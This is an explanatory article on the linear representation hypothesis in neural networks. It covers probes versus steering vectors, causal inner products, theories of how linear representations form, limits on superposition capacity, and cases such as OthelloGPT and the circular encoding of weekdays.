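# Linear representations of concepts in neural networks: whether they hold across tasks, layers and models, and what fails without them

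## What does it mean for a network to represent a concept linearly?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks encode concepts, such as the language of a text or the sex of the person it describes, as directions or flat subspaces in the space of their internal activations. Its best-known precursor is a 2013 finding about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. The vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" was close to the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man". The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread much later. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, but they don't all assume the same version of it.

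### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and turns it into another list, called the layer's activation, or hidden state, for that input. A list of d numbers, or vector, is also a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers often describe networks in geometric terms. In current language models, d is usually several thousand. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation for each token at each layer. In a transformer, the design that most language models use, this activation is a running sum called the residual stream, and every block adds its output to it. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, while feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time.

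A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from activations. It is linear if it only multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. With the weights collected in a vector w, that total is wᵀh. To change the model's behaviour, researchers add a multiple of a steering vector v to the activation while the model runs, so that h becomes h + av, and check whether the output shifts as intended. A common choice for v is the mean difference, which is the average activation over texts that have the concept minus the average over texts that lack it.

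Much of the confusion in this literature arises because w and v are both lists of d numbers, which a program stores in the same way.

### Four claims under one name

The word-embedding result is a claim about displacements. For any two inputs that differ only in the concept, one with value a and the other with value b,

h(b) − h(a) ≈ v,

with the same v every time. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, separate this from a looser version in which the difference is αv and the number α can change from pair to pair. Under the strict version one can start at "king", add v and land near "queen". Under the loose version one knows which way to go but not how far.

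A linear readout is a weaker property. It holds if some weights w and some threshold t exist such that

wᵀh > t when the concept is present, and wᵀh ≤ t when it is absent.

As Sonthalia and colleagues note, linear separability does not guarantee a consistent direction of change. A plane can perfectly separate two clouds of points even when the arrows joining matched points across it have widely different directions.

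Superposition rests on a much larger claim, about the make-up of the whole activation:

h = b + x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + x₃u₃ + …

Each u is the direction of one feature, each x is the strength of that feature for the current input, and b is a constant offset. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) state the hypothesis in roughly this form in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. The formula allows more features than the d dimensions, but then their directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap a little. This arrangement is called superposition. Işık (2026), in *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, illustrates how a feed-forward block could work with such a code. Rows of its first weight matrix detect "Michael" and "Jordan" in the activation, and a separate set of vectors, the columns of its second matrix, then adds a direction for "plays basketball".

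A concept may also need more than one number. In that case

h = b + Uz + (everything else),

where U is a matrix with k columns and z is a list of k numbers. Setting k = 1 gives back a single direction. Days of the week, which some language models arrange around a circle, need k = 2.

Whether a circular representation of the days of the week counts as linear depends on the definition. In an essay edited by Adam Jermyn for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledges that the group's earlier definition combined two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah keeps only the second, which requires that features combine by addition and that a feature grows more intense as its representation is scaled up. The circle of days is linear in this sense if moving outwards from the centre means more of the same day and moving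 around it means a different day. A representation in which distance from the centre stood for something other than intensity would not be linear. In Olah's view, multidimensional features would make little difference to interpretability research, whereas a failure of addition or scaling would reopen questions as basic as how to think about a network's weights.

### Reading a concept and changing it take different vectors

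Suppose an activation has only two numbers and carries two features, with directions u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8). These stand about 53 degrees apart. If feature 1 has strength 2 and feature 2 has strength 1, then

h = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

Adding u₁ to the activation raises feature 1 and leaves feature 2 unchanged. But projecting the activation onto u₁ doesn't measure feature 1 correctly, because the projection also includes feature 2 with a weight of 0.6, so u₁ᵀh is 2.6 instead of 2. A probe w that measures only feature 1 must satisfy wᵀu₁ = 1 and wᵀu₂ = 0. The first condition sets its first entry to 1. The second requires 0.6 plus 0.8 times the other entry to equal zero, so w = (1, −0.75) and wᵀh = 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. This probe is about 37 degrees away from u₁. It equals 1.5625u₁ − 0.9375u₂, so using it as a steering vector would raise feature 1 by about 1.56 and lower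 feature 2 by about 0.94 for each unit added.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give the general reason in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose we change the coordinates of the activation space to h′ = Ah, where A is any invertible matrix. A displacement v is a difference between two activations, so it becomes Av. A probe w must become A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A applied to w, to return the same score as before.

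In the example, the matrix A that sends u₁ to (1, 0) and u₂ to (0, 1) has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Under this change of coordinates, the steering direction stays at (1, 0) and the probe also moves to (1, 0). The angle between them falls from 37 degrees to zero while every probe score and every effect of steering stays the same, so the angle depends on the choice of coordinates.

Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only fixed rule that turns any probe into a matching displacement, whatever the coordinates, sends every probe to zero. For any probe w and any nonzero displacement, some coordinate change leaves w untouched but moves the displacement, so no nonzero displacement can match w in all coordinates. Matching the two requires an inner product, which defines lengths and angles, and the match then holds only under coordinate changes that preserve that inner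 product. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, each of which must state which coordinate changes count as mere re-description.

An attention block in a transformer compares a query vector with key vectors by taking their dot products. In ordinary dot-product attention, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every product, and so the model's output, unchanged, but it can change the angles between keys. A paper that explains a model's behaviour by these angles is therefore relying on something that could differ in a network with identical behaviour. The objection doesn't apply to angles in the residual stream, which this particular transformation leaves unchanged. A sceptic could reply that training produces one particular network and that its angles are facts about that network.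 Yao and colleagues accept this, but researchers then need evidence that the angles recur across training runs, which papers rarely provide.

Measurements on real models agree that the two roles come apart. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions, proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a dial. At large λ the direction is simply Δμ. Turning λ down tilts it away from whatever varies a lot within the classes, which helps a classifier. (In the two-number example, if feature 1 separates the classes and feature 2 varies freely inside them, the dial runs from u₁ towards w.) They compared steering at a fixed side effect, so that no direction could win by disturbing the model's predictions on neutral text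 more than the others. For truthfulness and sentiment, across three models and ten depths, the best probe was not the best steering direction in 59 of 60 cases, and steering favoured directions closer to the mean difference.

Trained probes can still steer well. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under conflicting instructions, the average of four separately trained probes reached 0.530 on the paper's steering score. A "mass-mean" direction, which should have steered best if only class separation mattered, reached 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. No single method seems to work for every concept, and a good probe score is little help in choosing which vector to add.

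### Park, Choe and Veitch's three versions and the causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) is the most influential attempt to connect reading a concept from a network's representations with changing it there. It studies the final step of a language model, which computes the probability of each possible next word. The model represents the text so far as a context vector λ and each word y in the vocabulary as a vector γ(y), and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λᵀγ(y)). The paper defines a concept as anything that can vary in isolation, and specifies it with pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Sex and language are causally separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover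 all four combinations.

In the subspace version of the hypothesis, the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on are all positive multiples of one vector g. The multiples have to be positive because g represents a change from male to female, and a negative multiple would represent the opposite change.

In the measurement version, a linear probe on the context vector λ predicts the concept. This follows from the subspace version, in which γ("queen") − γ("king") is a positive multiple of g. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are λᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")), which is therefore a positive multiple of λᵀg, so g can be used as the probe.

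In the intervention version, adding some vector s to λ raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds for any separable concept, such as "roi" over "king". This requires sᵀg to be positive and sᵀg′ to be zero for the probe g′ of every separable concept. In the example above, u₁ met these conditions, with w as the probe for its own feature and (0, 1.25) as the probe for feature 2.

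Each concept then has two vectors in different spaces, g for reading it and s for changing it. Training does not determine how to compare them, because it depends only on the model's probabilities. Those stay the same if one multiplies all the word vectors by A and all the context vectors by A⁻ᵀ. Park and colleagues therefore add the requirement that causally separable concepts be orthogonal under the chosen inner product. They call this a causal inner product and prove that, given enough separable concepts, it converts each g into its s. In the two-number example, its matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and multiplying this matrix by the probe (1, −0.75) gives u₁.

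For a real model they use

⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ g′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary, so that s = Cov(γ)⁻¹g. The formula relies on an assumption about words drawn at random from the vocabulary, namely that learning that such a word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Even then the inner product is not unique. A family with d free parameters satisfies the conditions, and they pick the simplest member.

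They tested this on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts, most of them grammatical or lexical. For 26 of the 27, the difference vector of a held-out word pair aligned with the average of the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. A French-to-Spanish direction computed from single words separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, but the male-to-female direction did not. Adding the male-to-female steering vector to the context "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

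The proofs cover only the last layer, but most probing and steering happens in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues offer a way to extend the unification to any layer. If v is both the probe and the steering vector, then (h + αv)ᵀv = hᵀv + α‖v‖², so steering along v raises the reading along v in proportion to α. This establishes little, because u₁ also passes the test and still mixes in 0.6 of feature 2 when used as a probe.

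### Random concepts look orthogonal too

In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. They reported that, under the same kind of inner product, the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the vector from "animal" to "mammal". In a 2024 post on the geometry of "feelings and nonsense", Golechha and Nandi reran the code on other word lists. They found that words for joy were roughly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random words were also roughly orthogonal.

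High dimensionality is part of the explanation. Two random unit vectors in n dimensions have an inner product with mean zero and variance 1/n, so in the Gemma model's 2,048 dimensions their typical cosine is about 0.02. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a longer version by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, showed that the choice of inner product adds to the effect. Using Cov(γ)⁻¹ amounts to whitening the word vectors, which spreads them out towards right angles. If the model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, and the theorems about hierarchies would then hold for any taxonomy, even an invented one. Real models have fewer dimensions than words, but Golechha and colleagues saw the same pictures when they used a random, untrained matrix of word vectors.

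Kiho Park acknowledged in the comments on the first post that the original experiments had lacked baselines. New experiments showed that shuffled concepts also gave orthogonality as long as one word set contained the other, as the set of animals contains mammals. When the researchers estimated the vectors from separate data to break that overlap, only the real concepts kept their orthogonality, so the result for hierarchies is not wholly an artefact. Still, near-orthogonality under a whitening inner product is poor evidence that a model has learned a particular concept. The alignment of word pairs in the original paper is better evidence, because Park and colleagues had already compared it with random pairs there.

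In ordinary, unwhitened geometry, departures from orthogonality are informative. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports substantial correlations between the directions for many meaning-related features. These correlations resemble those in human ratings of words, and they predict which other features change when one feature is steered.

### All features, or some of them

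None of these formulations specifies how many of a network's features are represented linearly. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith distinguishes two hypotheses. The weak hypothesis is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions. The strong hypothesis is that all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one speculative, and warns that finding more examples of linear features gives little reason to move from the weak hypothesis to the strong one.

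The difference matters for AI safety. One proposal is to list all of a model's features and check each of them, but the list would be complete only if the strong hypothesis held. People would also have to be able to understand each feature. Smith treats that as a separate assumption, since a network could use a direction for something like the counter in a program's loop, which means nothing in isolation. A network can also do some things without a direction for them. For example, it might make only legal knight moves by using many small circuits and rules of thumb, with no vector that represents the rule.

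Lee and colleagues ask whether the strong or the weak version could be refuted. They word the strong version as a claim about all features, so one counterexample is enough to refute it, and they count the circular representation of the days of the week as one. Smith's own wording covers only the "vast majority" of features, so one counterexample would not refute it. Under Olah's definition, the circle is not a counterexample at all, because it can obey addition and scaling. The weak version is too hard to refute, because its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature is not one of the "some" it covers.

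### What a testable claim has to name

The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is to stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. A claim becomes testable once it names a model, a location in that model, a feature and a dataset. The feature is then linearly represented if there are weights W and an offset b such that

the average over the dataset of loss(Wh + b, true value of the feature) ≤ ε,

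where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. If the loss simply counts mistakes, a probe with 92 per cent accuracy passes at a tolerance of 0.1 and fails at 0.05.

Each item on the list has changed a study's conclusion, or could. GloVe, a set of word embeddings, reportedly scored 75 per cent on one dataset of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", and under 30 per cent on a larger one when only the dataset changed. The choice of feature can matter even more. Researchers trained a small GPT model on records of the board game Othello, and linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent at one layer of the same network. Researchers who tested only for black and white would have reported a non-linear representation. Two papers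 can also use the same word for different features, as when one tests "gender" by turning "king" into "queen" and another by looking at sentences about nurses.

Lee and colleagues also want researchers to state whether each claim concerns the formation of a representation or its use. The inequality above covers only formation, because it shows that a weighted sum can extract the information. A probe can reach 99 per cent accuracy even if the network never uses that information again. To show use, researchers have to change the activation so that the feature takes a different value, and check that the output changes to what the new value implies.

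## Why would training produce linear representations?

Developers train language models to predict the next word, a task that doesn't explicitly require them to represent concepts as directions or subspaces. Most explanations of why linear representations form start from the model's last step, where the arithmetic is simple enough for proofs. Linear representations in earlier layers are much harder to explain.

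### Equal log-odds mean equal displacements

In the framework of Park and colleagues, the probability of word y is proportional to exp(λᵀγ(y)), where λ is the context vector and γ(y) is the word's vector. The function that turns these inner products into probabilities is called the softmax. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore λᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")).

Now suppose that in every context the odds of "queen" over "king" equal the odds of "woman" over "man". Subtracting the second pair's log-odds from the first pair's gives

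λᵀ[(γ("queen") − γ("king")) − (γ("woman") − γ("man"))] = 0

for every context vector λ. If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector satisfies this, so the two displacements are identical. A fixed change in log-odds corresponds to a fixed displacement because the softmax turns the addition of vectors into the multiplication of odds.

Real text only roughly satisfies the premise. In a chess book, for example, the odds of "queen" over "king" are mostly unrelated to the odds of "woman" over "man".

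The argument also works for contexts. If translating a text from English to French shifts the log-odds between any given pair of words by the same amount for every text, and the differences between word vectors span the space, then translation always moves λ by the same vector. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a more general formula from a model in which hidden concepts generate the text. In that model, λ is approximately a constant plus a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of each value of each concept, given the text so far. On this account, λ encodes how probable the text makes a concept, not just whether the concept is present.

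### What gradient descent adds

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) turned the log-odds argument into theorems about an idealised language. Each word in this language stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts, and the text so far determines some of the next word's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female.

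The log-odds theorem considers only contexts that don't determine a given concept. If the odds for that concept are the same in all of them, as they are when concepts are independent, then all the displacements for the concept are parallel within the space those contexts span. This is a weak result. It ignores contexts that determine the concept, where a direction for it is most needed. And if both values of the concept are equally likely, the log-odds are zero, so the part of each displacement that the theorem covers is also zero.

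Contexts that settle a concept need a different argument. After a text that makes the subject female, the probability of "king" should be close to zero, so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" should be as large as possible. No finite displacement achieves the ideal value, and the outcome depends on how training approaches it. Let a be the vector for a context that settles the matter as female, b the vector for one that settles it as male, and Δ the displacement from "king" to "queen". In simplified form, the training loss for this pair is

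exp(−aᵀΔ) + exp(bᵀΔ).

Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of a to Δ and subtracts a multiple of b. Δ keeps growing, so its random starting value matters less over time. An earlier theorem about classifiers shows that the direction of Δ converges to the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. The displacement from "man" to "woman" is updated with the same a and b, so it converges to the same direction.

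Jiang and colleagues also train the context vectors. If all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, a − b ends up pointing the same way as the word displacements. The same direction would then work for both reading the concept and changing it, though in general the two directions can differ.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the average cosine between displacements for the same concept was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, the average displacement between French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned better with related word concepts than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. This gap isn't surprising, because the gradient-descent theorems treat one concept and two contexts in isolation, while a real model fits many words and contexts at once.

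### Why the proofs stop at the last layer

The only activation in the softmax formula is the final vector λ. An earlier activation h affects the output through all the layers that follow it, so λ = F(h) for some complicated function F. Suppose we bend the space of h with an invertible non-linear map and build the inverse of that map into F. Every λ, every probability and the training loss stay the same, but straight lines in the old h become curves. A proof that relies only on the output probabilities therefore can't show that h represents concepts linearly. For this reason, Lee and colleagues object to papers that cite these theorems to justify linear methods in middle layers.

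Replacing a model's linear output step with a small non-linear network is enough to remove the guarantee of linear representations. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) made this change to a two-layer transformer trained on division modulo 97. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems, but in some runs a linear probe on the activations feeding the added network reached only about 20 per cent. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also worked. Saurez and colleagues take this as evidence that architecture, rather than training, explains linear representations. The result is equally compatible with the theorems of Jiang and colleagues, which assume a linear output step and would apply here only to the last layer inside the added network.

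The architectural explanation does apply to earlier layers. An attention head copies information from one token to another by multiplying the residual stream activation h by fixed matrices, known as its OV circuit. If this linear step extracts a feature, there is some vector w for which wᵀh depends only on the feature's value. "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" must then give the same wᵀh, so their activations can differ only at right angles to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the feature occupies a context-invariant subspace, one that stays the same whatever the wording.

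The theorem covers only "communicable" features, and linear decodability is already part of the definition of that term. If a linear step can extract a feature from every context, it follows almost immediately that one w works in every context. The theorem doesn't explain why a particular feature should be communicable. It also shows only that the feature can be read out, because activations with the right value of wᵀh can still vary in all other directions. It excludes features that work through non-linear steps, such as those that determine which tokens an attention head attends to.

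Saurez and colleagues also argue that a word's activation supplies the direction for its feature. In LLaMA3-8B, they compared the activation for a class name, such as "France", with the average activation for descriptions that never use the name. The name's activation was closer to the average for its own class than to those for other classes in 86 to 98 per cent of attention heads, depending on the dataset. This is better evidence of shared directions than the theorem is, but being closer to the right class is a much weaker condition than lying exactly along its direction.

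### How displacements become parallel during training

Jiang and colleagues describe the limit as training continues forever. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) work out the whole course of training for a simpler network and find that displacements need not end up parallel.

Their inputs vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They measure the cosine between two arrows, one from the average activation for red circles to that for red squares, and the other from blue circles to blue squares. A cosine of 1 means that shape has the same direction in both colours. Leaving out a constant, one can write the four averages as

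s·p + c·q + sc·r,

where s is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and p, q and r are vectors at right angles to one another. The red arrow is then 2(p + r) and the blue arrow is 2(p − r). Their cosine is

(1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = |r|² / |p|².

So only r, which encodes particular combinations of shape and colour, can pull the arrows apart.

The inputs have their own value of ν, and so do the targets the network learns to produce. For a network with one hidden layer and no non-linearity, Yang and colleagues prove that training ends at

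ν = √(ν_inputs × ν_targets).

If the inputs have ν = 0.5 (cosine 0.33) and the targets have ν = 0.08 (cosine 0.85), the hidden layer ends at ν = 0.2 (cosine 0.67). If the targets label shape and colour separately, their ν is zero and the arrows become exactly parallel. Next-word prediction has no such targets, because the target is whichever word came next.

A probe transfers less well when the cosine is lower. Suppose the blue squares and blue circles lie four standard deviations apart, with roughly bell-shaped scores. A shape probe built from red objects would misclassify about 2 per cent of blue ones at a cosine of 1, and about 9 per cent at 0.67.

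If ν_inputs × ν_targets is below 1 and the cosine starts below its final value, the cosine also overshoots that value during training, then falls back to it. Smaller initial weights bring the peak closer to 1 and make it last longer, so a training run of ordinary length could stop while the representation still looks perfectly linear.

In deeper networks of this kind, each layer multiplies ν by the same factor, moving it from its input value towards its target value. With six hidden layers and the numbers above, the final cosine is 0.63 in layer three and 0.81 in layer six.

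These exact results rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the output weights are always the best possible for the current activations, as if they trained much faster than everything else, and that the two values of each concept are symmetric in the data. They also use squared error rather than the loss used to train language models, and in the deep case they require all layers to grow at the same rate.

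Adding a non-linearity makes training less favourable to linear representations. A non-linear function of a shape term plus a colour term usually contains a term that depends on both, which r represents. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that the S-shaped error function and the ReLU never raise a positive cosine and generally lower it. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The same result holds for its "leaky" variants, which only shrink them. ReLU networks also depend less on their targets. In the balanced case they solve, perfect targets produce parallel arrows only if ν_inputs is at most 1. As ν_inputs grows without limit, the arrows approach opposite directions.

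To test the effect of the non-linearity, they switched it off in two large open models, in the feed-forward block just before the activations they measured. In DINOv3, a vision model, the cosine for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, it rose for all 18 translation concepts tested, and probe accuracy on new words improved by about one percentage point on average. The accuracy gain is small, but the direction of the effect is consistent, even though the proof doesn't cover GELU, the non-linearity these models use.

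### How many features fit

A linear code would be of little use if it held too few features. Superposition lets a layer hold more features than it has neurons, but with some interference between them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) quantifies this tradeoff and separates two properties that researchers often treat as one. Features have a linear representation if the activation h is a weighted sum of their directions, as in superposition. They have linear accessibility if each feature also has a probe vector w for which wᵀh is within a fixed error ε of that feature's strength. A later layer could use these probes to read the features from the activation.

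Suppose that at most k of the m features are active on any one input. If decoding can be non-linear, a number of neurons proportional to

k log(m/k)

is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of mostly zero numbers from a few measurements. The decoder searches through all the lists of strengths that could have produced h and picks the one with the smallest total size.

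A linear probe can't search, so it picks up some interference from every other active feature, and in the worst case all k contributions have the same sign. To keep the total below ε, Garg and colleagues make each overlap smaller than ε/k. The largest overlap among m random directions in d dimensions is roughly √(log m / d), so d must grow like k² log m. They prove that no other choice of directions and probes does much better, since every linear scheme needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons.

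For a million features, these formulas give the following values. They omit constant factors, so how each row grows matters more than the exact numbers.

| | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear decoding, sufficient: k ln(m/k) | 216 | 405 |
| Linear decoding, necessary: (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | 1,445 | 4,392 |
| Linear decoding, sufficient: k² ln m | 5,526 | 22,105 |

Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the number of neurons needed for non-linear decoding, but multiplies the number needed for linear decoding by three or four. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so superposition is possible even when every feature must be linearly decodable.

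The k² comes from requiring decoding to work for every possible combination of active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) relaxes this requirement. If the feature directions are random and the set of active features doesn't depend on them, the interference terms have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows with √k instead of k. On the order of k log m neurons are then enough for linear decoding to succeed with high probability on a given input. With a million features, 20 of them active, no noise and an allowed error of 0.5, Vompa's formula gives about 3,060 neurons for a 99 per cent chance that every estimate is within that error. The construction that Garg and colleagues use for their worst-case guarantee needs about 88,000. Language models have activations of several thousand numbers, which is enough for the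 probabilistic guarantee but not for the worst-case one. But training doesn't choose directions at random, and real features tend to occur together, so neither figure measures the capacity of an actual model.

Adding a threshold and a ReLU to the probe does not help in the worst case. Garg and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no features, because a function that never decreases can't separate two groups of inputs whose weighted sums overlap. This is compatible with an example in Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where a ReLU does help, because the two papers use different standards. In the example, two features share a single dimension, h = x₁ − x₂, and their strengths x₁ and x₂ are never negative and usually zero. ReLU(h) recovers x₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂ unless both features are active, whereas any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's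 variance unexplained. Shi and colleagues measure average error in the strengths, while Garg and colleagues consider whether a probe can always tell if a feature is active. To detect whether x₁ is active, a threshold on h works as well as the ReLU, and both fail when the two features are active and equal.

### What follows for middle layers

The capacity results show that networks have room for linear features, and the transformer's design suggests why they would be convenient. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly accessible feature in one step, and so can an attention head that copies it elsewhere. We would therefore expect middle layers to have linear readouts for features that many later parts of the network use. But this convenience doesn't rule out other codes. Vompa points to a proof that transformers can carry out step-by-step non-linear decoding over several layers,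 so a model could store and use features that no linear probe would recover.

Even if every feature were perfectly accessible to the next layer, much of the computation would remain unexplained. Garg and colleagues note that a layer with d neurons contains only d probes, far fewer than the features that might be available, so it must do something other than extract them one by one. Shi and colleagues add that computing new features can require more neurons than storing the results.

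The theories also don't match experimental results about depth. The proofs based on the softmax apply to the last layer, and in the deep networks of Yang and colleagues the cosine moves steadily from its input value to its final value, so it can't peak halfway. But Lee and colleagues report that experiments on language models usually find the clearest linear structure in middle layers, and they list the reason as an open problem. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In the networks studied, similarities between activations first reflected meaning, and later in training reflected only which output label was correct. The label-based pattern was concentrated near the output, while the meaning-based pattern could survive in earlier and middle layers. If large language models behave the same way, training them to predict the exact next word would partly erase from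 the last layer the relations between concepts that probes are used to find.

We can't predict from these arguments which concepts will be linear in a given middle layer. How often a fact appears in the training data seems to affect whether it is represented linearly, but the theorems about the softmax would hold even if the representations in a model's middle layers were highly nonlinear.

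## Which concepts are single directions and which are not?

Theory doesn't settle which concepts a middle layer will represent as directions, so researchers have to test each concept. The Othello experiments show why the result can depend heavily on how they define the concept.

### Othello: colour or ownership

In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs it encloses. OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer, learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, with no information about the board or the rules. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that non-linear probes could recover the board state from its activations but that linear probes did poorly.

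Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. "Mine" means a disc belonging to the player about to move. Linear probes for these labels were 91 per cent accurate after the first layer and 99.6 per cent at the best later layer. Linear probes for colour never exceeded 75 per cent, while non-linear ones reached 98.7 per cent.

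Even 75 per cent accuracy is only slightly better than guessing the disc colours. Averaged over a 60-move game, about 46 per cent of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73 per cent.

The reason is that colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and turn. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black if m and p are equal and white if they differ. Suppose a linear probe on m and p, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, gave a score above θ for black discs only. The two black cases would require

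w₁ + w₂ > θ and −w₁ − w₂ > θ,

and adding these gives θ < 0. The two white cases would require

w₁ − w₂ ≤ θ and −w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ,

which gives θ ≥ 0, a contradiction. A non-linear probe has no such difficulty. It can compute ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p), which is 2 for black discs and 0 for white ones.

Ownership is also the more useful concept for the task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which found nearly identical probe accuracies, points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. Nanda and colleagues checked that the network uses this information by adding "mine", "yours" or "empty" directions to the residual stream. When they flipped a disc this way, the network averaged 0.10 errors in predicting which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with the earlier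 non-linear editing method.

When a linear probe for a concept fails, the network may still linearly represent other concepts from which that one could be computed. But redefining concepts in a sufficiently contrived way could make almost anything look linear. This objection doesn't apply to the Othello result, because one simple redefinition worked for all 64 squares and also passed the intervention test.

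### Days of the week need two dimensions

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that no single direction could represent. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, then examined the part of the activation that each group accounted for. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each lay in order around a circle.

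The table below gives coordinates for the days of the week on an idealised circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle zero. The last column gives each day's position along a single direction, tilted 13 degrees from Monday to keep the two closest positions as far apart as possible.

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Position along one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
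| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.78 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.43 |

Along this line Monday and Tuesday are only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 in the plane, so a little noise would confuse them. Wednesday falls between Sunday and Saturday, so no threshold can separate it from all the other days. In the plane, a probe that points towards Wednesday scores 1 for Wednesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 works. The same is true of every other day, so each day has a linear readout even though "day of the week" as a whole needs two dimensions.

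On the circle, the same change also does not always correspond to the same displacement. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday (154 degrees) gives a point at 136 degrees, which is back towards Wednesday (103 degrees). Moving each day one day later takes a rotation by a seventh of a turn, which is a linear map but not the addition of a fixed vector.

Engels and colleagues count a feature that needs two coordinates as multi-dimensional only if it is irreducible, meaning that no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and one with a separate direction for each breed of dog would split in the second. When they scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 dictionary vectors for irreducibility, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked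 9th, 28th and 15th. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable examples, so it's unclear how common such features are.

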